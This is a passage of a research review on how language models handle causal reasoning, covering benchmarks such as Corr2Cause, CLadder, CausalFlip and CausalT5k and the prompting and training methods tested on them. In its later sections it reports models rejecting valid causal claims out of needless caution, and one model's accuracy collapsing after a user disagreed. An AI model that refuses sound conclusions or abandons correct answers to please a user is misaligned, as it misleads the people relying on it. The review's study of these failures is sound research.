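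Observational training probably taught the model a better way to calculate, which helps on every rung of the causal ladder. If it had taught the model to treat every question as observational, scores on the other kinds of question should have fallen, but they did not. Training shifted the two larger models towards summing over one or two variables at a time instead of writing out one very large sum. On the largest interventional problems, the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's traces that used this method rose from 40% to 98% after interventional training.

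Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The 7-billion model trained on interventional questions scored 40% on observational ones, compared with 57% after observational training. This must be partly because it had no practice at working backwards. It may also have learned to delete the arrows into whichever variable the question names, even when there is no intervention. Lu and colleagues trained each model on one rung at a time, so no model had to choose between the two calculations during training. A test of whether reward can teach the distinction should include both rungs in the same training run.

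Even so, these results count against Chang and Geng's conclusion that rewarding outcomes provides no interventional signal. Although the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 40% to 80% on the interventional questions where the observational and interventional answers can differ. All of these questions were about graphs it hadn't been trained on. This worked because the answers were exact probabilities, which a faulty method often gets wrong.

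The obvious obstacle to more training of this kind is a shortage of questions with known interventional answers. In *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026), language models write causal simulators, short programs that calculate each variable from its causes and some chance factors. Running the program with one variable fixed gives the correct answer to an interventional question. The models build each simulator one variable at a time, because they make more mistakes when they write a large simulator in a single attempt.

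Astorga and colleagues trained a 3-billion Qwen2.5 model on simulators with two, four, six and then eight variables. At each stage the model attempted the questions, and they fine-tuned it on its solutions that reached the right answer. The variables had meaningless four-letter names, so the model couldn't rely on facts from its earlier training. On new simulators with meaningless names, accuracy rose from 15% to 39%. On medical simulators, which weren't used in training, it rose from 18% to 31%.

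They also tested GPT-5.5, a 2026 frontier model from OpenAI, which scored 45% on the meaningless simulators and 61% on the medical ones. These scores are much lower than the near-perfect CLadder scores, but the test is also much stricter. The simulators have up to ten variables, and the model has to predict all of them correctly, not just answer yes or no.

GPT-5.5's scores provide little evidence about whether it distinguishes observing a variable from setting it, because they combine interventional and counterfactual questions and the test has no observational ones. *CauSim* also supplies the chance factors in its interventional questions, so the model only has to trace the program with one value replaced. There is good evidence that current frontier models can solve small causal problems, but these studies don't compare the models' answers to observational and interventional questions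 about the same graph.

### Correct formulas in the wrong notation

Asking for a formula instead of a number avoids the arithmetic, but He and colleagues show that the formula is a less reliable guide to which question the model answered than it seems. It seems to show this directly because P(Y|do(X)) contains a "do" and P(Y|X) doesn't.

In the crisis example, harm follows the policy in half of all crises, whether the government chose the policy or someone imposed it. P(Y|do(X), Z) and P(Y|X, Z) are equal because, once Z specifies whether there is a crisis, nothing else links the government's choice to the harm. A grader that compares formulas symbol by symbol would still accept one and reject the other.

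The program DoVerifier checks whether the rules of probability and Pearl's do-calculus can turn one formula into another for a given graph. Do-calculus has three rules, which apply only when the graph meets certain conditions. The first allows adding or dropping an irrelevant observation, the second allows exchanging setting a variable for observing it where no confounding remains, and the third allows adding or dropping an intervention that makes no difference. DoVerifier tries the possible steps in turn until it finds a match or reaches a limit, which was 20 steps in the CLadder test.

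He and colleagues asked four small models for formulas on CLadder and graded them in three ways, including with GPT-4o as a judge:

| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 80% | 58% | 84% |

Exact matching rejected more than a third of Mistral-7B's formulas, and most of those rejections were wrong. Most of the equivalences that DoVerifier found were between interventional and observational formulas. CLadder's answer key uses observational formulas, so exact matching could reject a correct formula because it contained "do". GPT-4o was not an adequate substitute for a formal check, and for two of the models it accepted far fewer formulas than even exact matching did.

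This leniency makes it harder to tell whether a model distinguishes the questions. Where there is no confounding, P(Y|X) equals P(Y|do(X)), so DoVerifier will accept P(Y|X) even from a model that ignored the intervention. That is the right way to grade the formula, but only formulas for confounded graphs can show whether the model took the intervention into account.

In He and colleagues' experience, most errors come from misapplying causal rules rather than misreading the question. This fits the results of their feedback experiment, in which a program checked each formula against the graph and gave the model specific warnings, for example that it was conditioning on a variable through which the treatment acts. After one round of feedback, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 73% to 93% and Gemma-7B-it from 84% to 87%. He and colleagues say the feedback often corrected P(Y|X) to P(Y|do(X)) but helped less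 when the model had the graph wrong.

If that holds up, a prompt that names the confounder or mediator should help more than a general request for a causal answer. The experiment can't establish this because it had no comparison group in which the models simply tried again. He and colleagues acknowledge that a second attempt may account for some of the gain.

### When the prompt leaves out the graph

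Users rarely provide a graph, so a model has to recognise the causal structure from the subject matter. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) tests this with everyday events and pairs of similar questions with opposite answers. In one pair, the first question is whether more umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the second is whether the monsoon season will cause more umbrella sales and traffic jams. The answers are no and yes, because the monsoon is a confounder.

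Other pairs reverse the pattern. In one, typing practice does improve typing speed during "city budget week", which causes neither the practice nor the speed. A model therefore can't learn to always answer no to one form of question and yes to the other. Wang and colleagues also put one question from each pair in the training set and its partner in the test set, so copying the answer to the most similar training question would always give the wrong answer.

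Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in three ways and tested it on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures. Besides confounders, the questions covered chains, where one event affects another through a third, and colliders, where two events affect the same third event.

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
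| Answers with written reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Written reasoning, gradually dropped from the training target | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Training on reasoning about the structure helped a great deal, but training on the answers alone barely helped. The poor results in the first two rows probably arose because the model learned little from bare answers. Wang and colleagues attribute those results to models matching similar wording, but that can't be the main explanation, because a model that copied the answers to similarly worded training questions would have scored close to zero, not above 50%.

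A follow-up test by Wang and colleagues provides better evidence that wording affects accuracy. They inserted the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points for the model trained on full written reasoning, and by 9 points for the model whose training gradually removed the written reasoning. The causal structure hadn't changed, so some of the original accuracy must have depended on the form of the text.

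CausalFlip shows that a small model can learn to use causal structure that the prompt doesn't spell out. But both questions in each pair are about causes, so a model could do well without distinguishing an observational question, such as how common traffic jams are on days when umbrella sales are high, from an interventional one, such as what would happen to traffic if a shop gave umbrellas away.

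The tests with a supplied graph have the opposite weakness, because they give the model causal information that a user usually couldn't provide. Lu and colleagues' prompts state whether someone observed a variable or set it, and they list arrows showing which variables affect which. A minister asking about an emergency policy could word the question just as clearly but usually couldn't supply the arrows. A model could then calculate perfectly and still give the wrong risk because it assumed that the policy causes crises, when crises actually prompt the policy. Another benchmark, Corr2Cause, partly tests whether models can work out the arrows themselves, by giving them statements about correlations and asking which causal conclusions follow.

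## Inferring causation from statements of correlation

Corr2Cause comes from *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Each problem lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then gives a causal hypothesis such as "A directly causes C". The model has to judge whether the hypothesis follows from the list.

Language models from 2023 did little better than chance at inferring causation from statements of correlation. Researchers have since raised scores substantially with prompts that take the model step by step through a procedure for finding causes. General requests to think about causation raised scores much less in the few experiments that included them.

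### How the problems are made

The variables are just letters, so a model can't rely on what it knows about the world. The premise describes them as a closed system, which means no hidden variable affects them. It then lists every correlation and independence, including the conditional ones. A and B are independent given C if, among cases with the same value of C, knowing A doesn't help predict B.

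Jin and colleagues generated all 6,325 distinct causal graphs without loops that have two to six variables, and derived the independences that each one implies. Different graphs often imply the same independences, so they grouped those that do into 2,376 Markov equivalence classes, with an average of 2.66 graphs each. A hypothesis counts as valid only if it is true in every graph in the class.

A "no" therefore means that the hypothesis doesn't follow from the correlations, though it may still be true. A correct "no" is a minimal form of causal caution. To answer "yes" correctly, the model must recognize that the correlations do imply the hypothesis.

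The full dataset has 207,972 problems, of which 18.6% have a valid hypothesis. Each hypothesis states one of six relations between two variables: the first causes the second directly or indirectly, the second causes the first directly or indirectly, or the two have a common cause or a common effect. The test set has 1,162 problems, nearly all with five or six variables.

### A case with three variables

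Suppose A and B are independent, and each is correlated with C. Nothing in the premise makes A and C independent, even conditionally, so an arrow must join them, and the same goes for B and C. No arrow joins A and B. That leaves four possible graphs:

- A → C → B. A affects B through C, so A and B would be correlated.
- A ← C ← B. B affects A through C, so they would again be correlated.
- A ← C → B. C is a confounder, so they would be correlated here too.
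- A → C ← B. Neither affects the other and they share no cause, so they are independent.

Only the last graph fits, so "A directly causes C" is valid. For example, let A and B be two fair coins, and let C hold if at least one of them lands heads. As with the barometer, seeing that C holds raises the probability that A landed heads from 1/2 to 2/3, but making C hold leaves it at 1/2. Corr2Cause doesn't require either number, but a model needs the arrows to determine that they differ.

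The conclusion depends on the benchmark's assumptions, including faithfulness, which rules out influences that cancel exactly. For example, if C equals A plus noise, and B equals C minus A plus separate noise, then A's direct influence on B cancels its influence through C. A and B are then independent, and each is correlated with C, even though C causes B.

The closed system is a much stronger assumption in practice. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 turn the three-variable pattern into a story in which eating junk food and watching television are independent of each other and each is correlated with obesity. In a closed system, it follows that junk food causes obesity. In the real world, low income might lead people to eat junk food and also to gain weight for other reasons. As long as income was unrelated to watching television, the same pattern would appear even if junk food did not cause obesity.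 A model that declined to conclude that junk food causes obesity in real people would be right, but its answer would be marked wrong.

Other patterns leave the direction open even in a closed system:

| Pattern | Graphs that fit | Directions that follow |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are independent, and each is correlated with C | A → C ← B | A causes C, and B causes C |
| All three are correlated, but A and B are independent given C | A → C → B, A ← C ← B, A ← C → B | None |
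| All three are correlated, with no independence of any kind | Six, one for each order of the variables | None |

In the second row, C causes B in two of the three graphs, but the correct verdict on "C directly causes B" is no. The crisis example belongs in the third row, because crises, the policy and harm are all correlated and no two of them become independent given the other variable. A model that solved Corr2Cause perfectly would therefore answer no to every hypothesis about these variables, including true ones such as "crises cause the policy".

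### Near chance in 2023

Because most hypotheses are invalid, a model that always answers no is right about 85% of the time. Researchers therefore report F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted hypotheses that are valid) with recall (the share of valid hypotheses that the model accepts). A model that always answers no scores 0 out of 100 on F1, and the random baseline scores 20.

Jin and colleagues tested 17 models. GPT-4 scored 29. The highest score was 33, from BART MNLI, a much smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Even these scores overstate the models' reasoning ability, because GPT-3 Curie scored 26, only three points below GPT-4, by answering yes to everything.

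GPT-4 rejected every hypothesis that one variable directly causes another, although about one in six was valid. It accepted every valid hypothesis about a common cause, but its scores imply that it accepted about 86% of all such hypotheses, when only about 10% were valid. A model would answer this way if it had learned the rule of thumb that correlation isn't causation and a common cause is probably responsible, but couldn't tell when the rule applies.

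Fine-tuning on the benchmark produced high scores, but they dropped when the variable names or wording changed. RoBERTa-Large MNLI, a model of the same kind as BART MNLI, reached 94.7 after fine-tuning. Its score fell to 67.9 when Jin and colleagues reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X, and to 55.5 when they reworded the hypotheses, for example by changing "directly causes" to "directly affects". GPT2-Large's score fell from 94.3 to 32.0 with the new letters.

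None of these changes affects which conclusions follow, so the models must have learned something about the wording. Likely candidates include phrases such as "a cause for" and "for D but", which Jin and colleagues found disproportionately often in invalid hypotheses. A model could score well by learning such regularities.

### PC-SubQ and the PC algorithm

The reasoning in the three-variable case is a simple example of the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal structure. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes the links that the independences rule out, and then works out the directions of as many remaining links as it can. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) turned the algorithm into eight fixed subquestions, a method they call PC-SubQ.

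The table follows a case with a fourth variable, D. As before, A and B are independent. D is correlated with the other three, but it is independent of A given C and of B given C.

| | What the model has to do | Step of the PC algorithm | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Link every pair of variables | Set up the graph | All six links |
| 2 | Remove the link between any two variables that are independent, outright or given others | Remove links | A–C, B–C, C–D |
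| 3 | List every path made of two links | Find colliders | A–C–B, A–C–D, B–C–D |
| 4 | Keep the paths whose ends have no link between them | Find colliders | All three |
| 5 | Decide which of these paths have both arrows pointing at the middle variable | Find colliders | A → C ← B |
| 6 | Add those arrows to the graph | Find colliders | A → C, B → C, C–D |
| 7 | Direct other links so that no new colliders appear | Direct the remaining links | A → C, B → C, C → D |
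| 8 | Check the hypothesis against the graph | None | "A influences D through some mediator(s)" is valid |

The answer to subquestion 5 depends on which variables make the two ends of a path independent. A and B are independent without conditioning on C, so C must be a collider between them. A and D are independent only given C, so C can't be a collider on that path. Subquestion 7 then determines the direction of the last link, which must run from C to D. If D pointed at C, C would be a collider between A and D, which subquestion 5 already ruled out.

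The model receives one subquestion at a time, with worked examples for that step. Its answers carry over to later prompts, but its reasoning doesn't. Each subquestion takes two calls, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, so each problem takes 16 calls.

The rule for subquestion 7 is too broad. As Sgouritsa and colleagues word it, if one link of a two-link path points at the middle variable, the other must point away from it. That is correct only when the two end variables are not linked to each other. Suppose D causes A, B and C, and A and B also cause C. D causes C in every graph that fits the resulting correlations, but applying the rule to the path from A through C to D gives the opposite result, that C causes D. A model that followed the instructions perfectly would get this case wrong, so some of the remaining errors may come from the prompt.

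Sgouritsa and colleagues compared PC-SubQ with five simpler prompts:

- the plain question
- the question with an invitation to reason step by step
- the question with a suggestion to apply the PC algorithm
- six solved examples without reasoning
- the same six examples with reasoning

PC-SubQ had the highest F1 on all five models tested (Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Ultra 1.0, PaLM 2 L, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo), though GPT-4-turbo was tested on only a fifth of the problems. PaLM 2 L's F1 rose from 30 with solved examples and reasoning to 64 with PC-SubQ, and it got 88.7% of its answers right. But Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, note that most of the models stayed below 50, and that nearly all of them gained less than 10% over the best simpler prompt.

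The method still worked well when the wording changed. Sgouritsa and colleagues changed the letters in the prompt's worked examples but not in the test problems, so the two no longer matched. PaLM 2 L's score didn't fall. When they paraphrased the examples instead, it fell slightly. The model also solved the junk food story and a two-variable story about ice cream sales and swimming pools, though two stories are very limited evidence.

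Accuracy was close to 100% with up to four variables and lower with five or six. The test set had no valid hypotheses with two or four variables, so always answering no would have scored 100% on those problems.

### Do reasoning models still need the procedure?

Reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer, do far better on Corr2Cause than the models of 2023, at least when the prompt describes the PC algorithm. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 65 when Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar gave them a single prompt that listed the algorithm's steps. The researchers call this a zero-shot baseline because the prompt includes no solved examples, but it does supply the procedure.

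They then split the procedure into four prompts, for the links, the colliders, the remaining directions and the verdict. A small program passed each answer to the next prompt. The scores rose to 84 and 80. The models also wrote about three times as much, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning rather than from splitting the procedure.

Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, provide the best controlled evidence. They compare their method with a simpler prompt that explains the PC algorithm and asks for the verdict directly. In their method, the model first works out the graph itself, without an outside program, by filling in a form with the links, colliders and directions. It leaves a link undirected if the evidence doesn't settle its direction. The model then gets the completed form back and judges the hypothesis.

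| Model | Study | F1, PC steps in one prompt | F1, in stages or with a written graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | 65 | 80 |
| o3-mini | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar | 66 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Sun and colleagues | 39 | 60 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Sun and colleagues | 76 | 86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Sun and colleagues | 77 | 86 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Sun and colleagues | 85 | 87 |
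| GPT-5.4-mini | Sun and colleagues | 85 | 89 |

The extra structure still helps, but it helps the strongest models least. The figures for Qwen3.5-27B are averages of three runs, in which the gain ranged from 4 to 13 points. Each other row is from a single run, so gains of two or three points could be noise. None of these models is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, and those that are may well gain nothing from the extra structure on graphs this small.

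Results may differ for larger graphs. In pilot tests with seven variables, Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B scored 28 on one set of graphs when given the PC steps in one prompt and 92 when it wrote the graph down first. On a set with eight variables, its score rose from 9 to 60.

Renaming variables or paraphrasing hypotheses makes much less difference to Qwen3.5-27B than it did to the fine-tuned models that Jin and colleagues tested. With the PC steps in one prompt, Qwen3.5-27B scored 73 on the original problems in one run, 72 with renamed variables and 75 with paraphrased hypotheses. With a written graph, the scores were 86, 83 and 84. Qwen3.5-27B wasn't trained on the benchmark for the experiment, so it had less opportunity to learn patterns in the benchmark's wording.

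Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that neither fine-tuning nor prompting can make a model reliably distinguish graphs that produce nearly the same text, and that the problem worsens as graphs grow. The scores above seem inconsistent with a fundamental barrier, at least for graphs of up to six variables.

One of their examples also misdescribes the task. They write that A → C → B and A ← C → B produce identical premises but "require opposite labels". In Corr2Cause, each pair of premise and hypothesis has only one label, which is "no" if the hypothesis is true in one of those graphs and false in the other.

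Their alternative relies on interventional questions. The model proposes candidate graphs and answers questions such as whether one variable would change if someone set another. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each graph. They report that this raised GLM-5.1's score from 34 to 93. But nobody carries out these interventions, so any real gain must come from the model using the premise better.

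The low starting score is also suspicious. Roy and Parbhoo report that GLM-5.1 was 37.5% accurate on the plain question, so if the usual share of hypotheses was valid, the model must have accepted more than half of the invalid ones. They also describe a test set of 7,524 problems, whereas the published one has 1,162. Their extended benchmark, with up to 24 variables, contains only invalid hypotheses. A model that always answered no would score 100%, so the benchmark can't show whether a model recognises a valid conclusion.

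### Asking for care or supplying the procedure

The prompts that fixed most of the fault on small graphs contain a method for solving the problem. A causal instruction does not, and neither does a request such as "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships", which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) uses with scenarios described in words. The gains from PC-SubQ and its successors are therefore not evidence that such general instructions work.

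Jin and colleagues tried something closer to a general instruction on GPT-3.5. They told the model that it had "profound knowledge of causal inference", gave it two solved examples and asked it to think step by step. Its F1 rose from 22 to 25, still below the 26 for accepting every hypothesis. The model accepted more hypotheses, which raised recall from 28% to 48%, but precision stayed at about 17%, so the hypotheses it accepted were no more likely to be correct.

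Naming the right method isn't enough either, at least for older models. On all five models, PC-SubQ beat a prompt that suggested the PC algorithm without explaining how to apply it. Those models had very probably been trained on descriptions of the algorithm, so they lacked the ability to carry it out unaided rather than knowledge of it.

Sun and colleagues made the most direct comparison, on Qwen3.5-27B. They kept the form and the second turn but replaced the explanation of the PC algorithm with a minimal instruction to "produce a causal analysis". The table shows single runs on the same problems. The counts in its first row follow from the reported F1 and accuracy.

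| What the model received | Valid hypotheses accepted (of 180) | Invalid hypotheses accepted (of 982) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a causal analysis, with the graph form | 42 | 10 | 36 |
| PC steps, immediate verdict | 119 | 27 | 73 |
| PC steps, analysis in prose, then verdict | 128 | 71 | 68 |
| PC steps, with the graph form, then verdict | 152 | 20 | 86 |

With only the general request, the model rarely accepted a conclusion that didn't follow, but it also rejected more than three quarters of those that did, so its correct rejections alone could give a misleading impression of careful causal reasoning. Explaining the procedure more than tripled the number of valid conclusions it accepted, while the number of invalid ones rose only from 10 to 20.

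This is an imperfect test of a causal instruction, because the model had to fill in fields for colliders and forced directions without being told how to find them, which may have made it do worse than on the plain question. A cleaner experiment would give a recent model the plain question, the same question with a request for causal care, and the same question with the PC steps. Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) ran part of this experiment on an older model, Qwen3-32B, in *Structured Thinking Matters*. It scored 33 on the plain question and 48 when it first wrote down a graph of the correlations, without instructions for the full PC procedure. The higher score is still far below what later models reached with the procedure.

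The third row of the table shows that an extra turn doesn't explain the gain. Qwen3.5-27B accepted far more invalid hypotheses when it wrote its analysis in prose than when it gave its verdict at once. Graph vocabulary alone didn't help either. Qwen3.6-27B scored 75 when the prompt used that vocabulary but didn't require a written graph, and 76 with the ordinary PC prompt.

In this method, the written graph also affects the verdict. In 192 problems, Sun and colleagues hid the premise and gave Qwen3.5-27B either the correct graph or another possible graph for which the right answer was the opposite. Replacing the correct graph with the other one switched the verdict to match in 90% of cases, while reordering the correct graph's entries changed it in 1%. When the premise was visible, the wrong graph changed the verdict in only 28% of cases, presumably because the premise contradicted the graph.

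Most of the remaining errors came from building the graph. Qwen3.5-27B produced no graph or a malformed one in about a fifth of problems. When the graph was properly formed, it implied the correct verdict 98.4% of the time, and the model's verdict matched the graph 98.7% of the time.

On one test problem with the PC steps in a single prompt, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters of reasoning, misapplied the test for independence and dropped the link between A and D. It then rejected a valid hypothesis that A and C have a common effect. When it had to write the graph down first, it kept the link and answered correctly. The model had made a bookkeeping error rather than confusing correlation with causation. A reminder to be careful about causation would not have corrected that error, and could have made the model more confident in rejecting the valid hypothesis.

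## Worded scenarios and requests for advice

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice describe their situation in ordinary words and ask what to do, rather than listing correlations and asking which conclusions follow. Recent models readily warn about confounders when a prompt raises the question of causation, but they often leave the warning out when asked for a plan. It is much less clear whether a causal instruction also changes the advice, because the main experiments measured warnings and yes-or-no verdicts.

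### Six business scenarios, asked in two ways

In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Hiroshi Okumura tested causal caution with six scenarios about companies that adopt generative AI. Each describes an improvement with more than one possible explanation. In one, consultants spend 40% less time writing reports after their firm introduces AI tools, but the firm may have improved its workflow at the same time. In another, a department that adopts AI agents holds fewer meetings, though it may have adopted them as part of a plan to cut meetings.

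The academic version of each prompt gave the findings and asked the model to examine them "academically and logically from the perspective of causal relationships". It then asked whether the findings showed that AI had caused the improvement. The advisory version asked for help with a decision, for example "How should we draw up an implementation plan?" Okumura ran each prompt in Japanese ten times on each of four models, which produced 480 responses in total.

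Claude Opus 4.7, which was also one of the four models, scored each response:

- 0: treats the correlation as causal, with no reservation
- 1: adds only a vague reservation, such as "please consider carefully"
- 2: names a specific alternative explanation, such as a confounder
- 3: describes the limits of the evidence accurately, for instance by explaining the need for a control group

A score of 2 or 3 counted as causal caution. In a second experiment, Okumura ran the advisory prompts again and followed each answer with one sentence asking the model to reconsider its judgment from a causal perspective. The table shows how often the responses were cautious.

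| Model | Academic prompt | Advisory prompt | Advisory prompt, second experiment | After the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 18% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 17% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 13% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 7% | 73% |

The scoring seems adequate for differences this large. Okumura scored 50 of Opus 4.7's advisory responses without seeing the automatic scores, and the two sets of scores agreed on 90% of the responses. The significance tests are less meaningful because they treat ten runs of one prompt as ten independent observations. The experiment covers only six situations, all about the same kind of business decision.

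### What else differed between the prompts

Okumura attributes the drop to the advisory setting, and suggests that training models to be helpful discourages them from raising doubts. But only the academic prompt contained a causal instruction. To separate the effect of the setting from that of the instruction, a study would need to request advice with the causal instruction and an academic assessment without it.

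The evidence in the prompts differed too. Okumura writes that both versions presented identical statistics, but five of the six advisory prompts in the appendix contain none. In one, a company wants to adopt AI agents to become more efficient and asks, "Where should we start?" The appendix describes the missing figures as shared background, but every trial ran in a new session, so the model did not have them. Without a reported correlation in those five prompts, it had little basis for warning about confounding. A good adviser might still question whether the agents would help, but that is a different skill from interpreting data carefully.

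The report-writing scenario was the exception, since both versions included the 40% figure. In this scenario, 34 of the 40 advisory responses were cautious, compared with 1 of 200 in the other five. Both Claude models and GPT 5.5 were cautious in all ten of their responses each, so the advisory setting made no difference for them. Gemini was cautious in four of ten, down from at least five in the academic version, since only five of its 60 academic responses across the six scenarios lacked caution.

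Okumura attributes the exception to the wording of the question, "How should we judge this?", which doesn't assume that the company will go ahead. The wording may contribute, but the presence of the data explains the exception at least as well. The experiment has only one scenario of this kind, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. The fall from over 90% to under 20% is therefore weak evidence that models ignore confounding when asked for advice.

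### Asking the model to reconsider

The second experiment is closer to a test of a causal instruction because it compares answers before and after the request. The request named no confounder and, unlike PC-SubQ, supplied no procedure. The models came up with the alternative explanations themselves, so they must have had the relevant knowledge when they wrote their first answers. Okumura is right to conclude that a lack of ability doesn't explain the missing caution.

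It is less clear that the causal wording produced the change. Okumura acknowledges not running a neutral control, such as "please think about it again". A control matters because almost any follow-up can shift a model's answers. On 304 causal claims in *CausalT5k*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3% after a user disagreed, while GPT-5.2's fell from 87.8% to 84.5%.

Chang and Geng's experiment is the nearest substitute for the missing control. They took 170 causal questions that GPT-4 Turbo had answered wrongly and tried several ways of getting it to correct itself. When they asked "Are you sure this is correct?" and told it to critically re-evaluate the causal link, it corrected 52.9% of the answers. With Self-Refine, a general method in which a model critiques and revises its own work, it corrected 14.8%. The difference suggests that the causal wording helps, although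 asking "Are you sure" also hints that something is wrong.

Okumura's study also included only scenarios that called for caution, so a model could score 100% by attaching the same warning to every answer. None of the scenarios resembled the lottery version of the crisis example, where a warning about confounding would be unnecessary.

Needless caution does occur. *CausalT5k* includes a balanced set of 100 cases, some with valid causal claims and some with invalid ones:

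| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 96% |

In one example, Claude Haiku 3.5 denied that striking a match had caused it to light, arguing that oxygen and the absence of wind were also necessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected all the invalid claims but also four in ten valid ones, so a test with only invalid claims would give it a perfect score.

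### Warnings and estimates

Even after a well-placed warning, the manager does not know how much time the tools would save. Suppose the consulting firm's new workflow cut report-writing time by 25%, and the AI tools then cut the remaining time by 20%. The reports would take 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 of the original time, which is the 40% reduction in the scenario. In that case, a company that buys the tools but keeps its old workflow should expect a 20% reduction.

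A response could name the workflow as a confounder, score 2, and still base its staffing plan on a 40% saving. Okumura didn't ask for estimates or record whether the recommendations changed. The second experiment shows that models mention more after being asked to think about causes, but not whether they calculate a different quantity. A follow-up could ask for the expected saving in prompts with and without the causal instruction, and include the workflow figures in both.

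Chang and Geng asked GPT-4o whether eating more chocolate would produce more Nobel laureates, and gave it a critique that named national wealth as the confounder. GPT-4o agreed that wealth drives both chocolate consumption and the number of laureates, but still concluded that "the evidence weakly supports a positive relationship". That conclusion fairly describes the correlation, but it does not answer the question about the effect of eating more chocolate.

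It is hard to tell how common this is. *CausalT5k* reports that five models named the flaw in 77% to 91% of 1,000 cases, but in 48% to 55% of all cases they named it and then failed to correct their final answer. Yet Chang and Geng, who also worked on *CausalT5k*, report that the same five models judged 92% to 99% of claims correctly on a test set of the same name and size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't have judged 99.4% of the claims correctly while wrongly endorsing 55% of them. The 55% must come from a stricter standard than the yes-or-no answer, so it is not good evidence that models endorse half of the claims they have just criticised.

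### Rung collapse on direct questions

To measure rung collapse, Chang and Geng used 1,360 *CausalT5k* scenarios in which a correlation makes a causal claim tempting. In a typical scenario, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. Chang and Geng asked the model, "Is the claim causally valid?" and told it to answer yes or no before explaining. They counted every "yes" as rung collapse.

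| Model | Rung collapse |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.9% |

*CausalT5k* itself gives a figure of 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, but by either figure the better models seldom accepted a bad causal claim. But the correct answer is "no" in all 1,360 scenarios, so a model that always said no would have a collapse rate of zero. Chang and Geng attribute Claude's low rate to its habit of listing missing controls and possible confounders. A general readiness to say no would produce the same rate, and two other Claude models showed that readiness on the balanced set.

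Some of the errors are also debatable. All six models accepted the claim that printing money caused Germany's hyperinflation in the early 1920s. The answer key lists this as survivorship bias, because nobody observed what would have happened under other policies. By that standard, hardly any historical event would have an established cause. Chang and Geng themselves question the labels of three of the other five cases that every model got wrong. A few doubtful labels matter little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they matter more for GPT-5.2, which made only 50 errors in total.

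When Chang and Geng repeated the test two months later with the same prompt and scoring, GPT-5.2's error rate rose from 3.7% to about 99%, while GPT-4 Turbo made 170 errors both times. They suggest that OpenAI may have changed the model behind the interface. But to go from 50 errors to roughly 1,350, GPT-5.2 would have to accept almost every bad claim put to it, so a fault in collecting or reading the answers seems more likely.

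Chang and Geng also report rung collapse on 31% to 48% of interventional questions from CLadder, but they count every wrong answer as rung collapse. CLadder questions require calculation, so an arithmetic slip would count too. The sample had equal numbers of yes and no answers, so guessing would be wrong half the time.

### Why models can pass one test and fail the other

A collapse rate of a few percent is compatible with advice that almost never mentions confounding, because the two studies used different kinds of prompts. They also used different models, so the comparison is loose. Chang and Geng present a claim with the evidence for it and ask whether the claim is valid. That question is itself a causal instruction, and "no" is a complete answer to it. In most of Okumura's advisory prompts, the user takes the benefits of AI for granted and asks what to do next.

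A model could reject the claim that AI agents reduce meetings and still write a rollout plan for someone who has already decided to use them. In one advisory prompt, a supervisor has ordered a department to adopt AI fully, and an employee needs an implementation plan. The employee hasn't asked whether AI raises productivity and may have no say in the decision. A model can reasonably leave a discussion of confounders out of its answer, though a sentence on how the department could check the results would be useful.

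A low collapse rate shows that a model can evaluate a causal claim when asked, and low causal caution shows that it often doesn't do so unprompted. In the crisis example, the minister would do better to ask "Do these records show that the policy reduces harm?" before asking for an implementation plan. The answer would only be a verdict on the evidence, so the minister would still need the comparison of 6.8% with 10.5%.

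### What causal critique corrects

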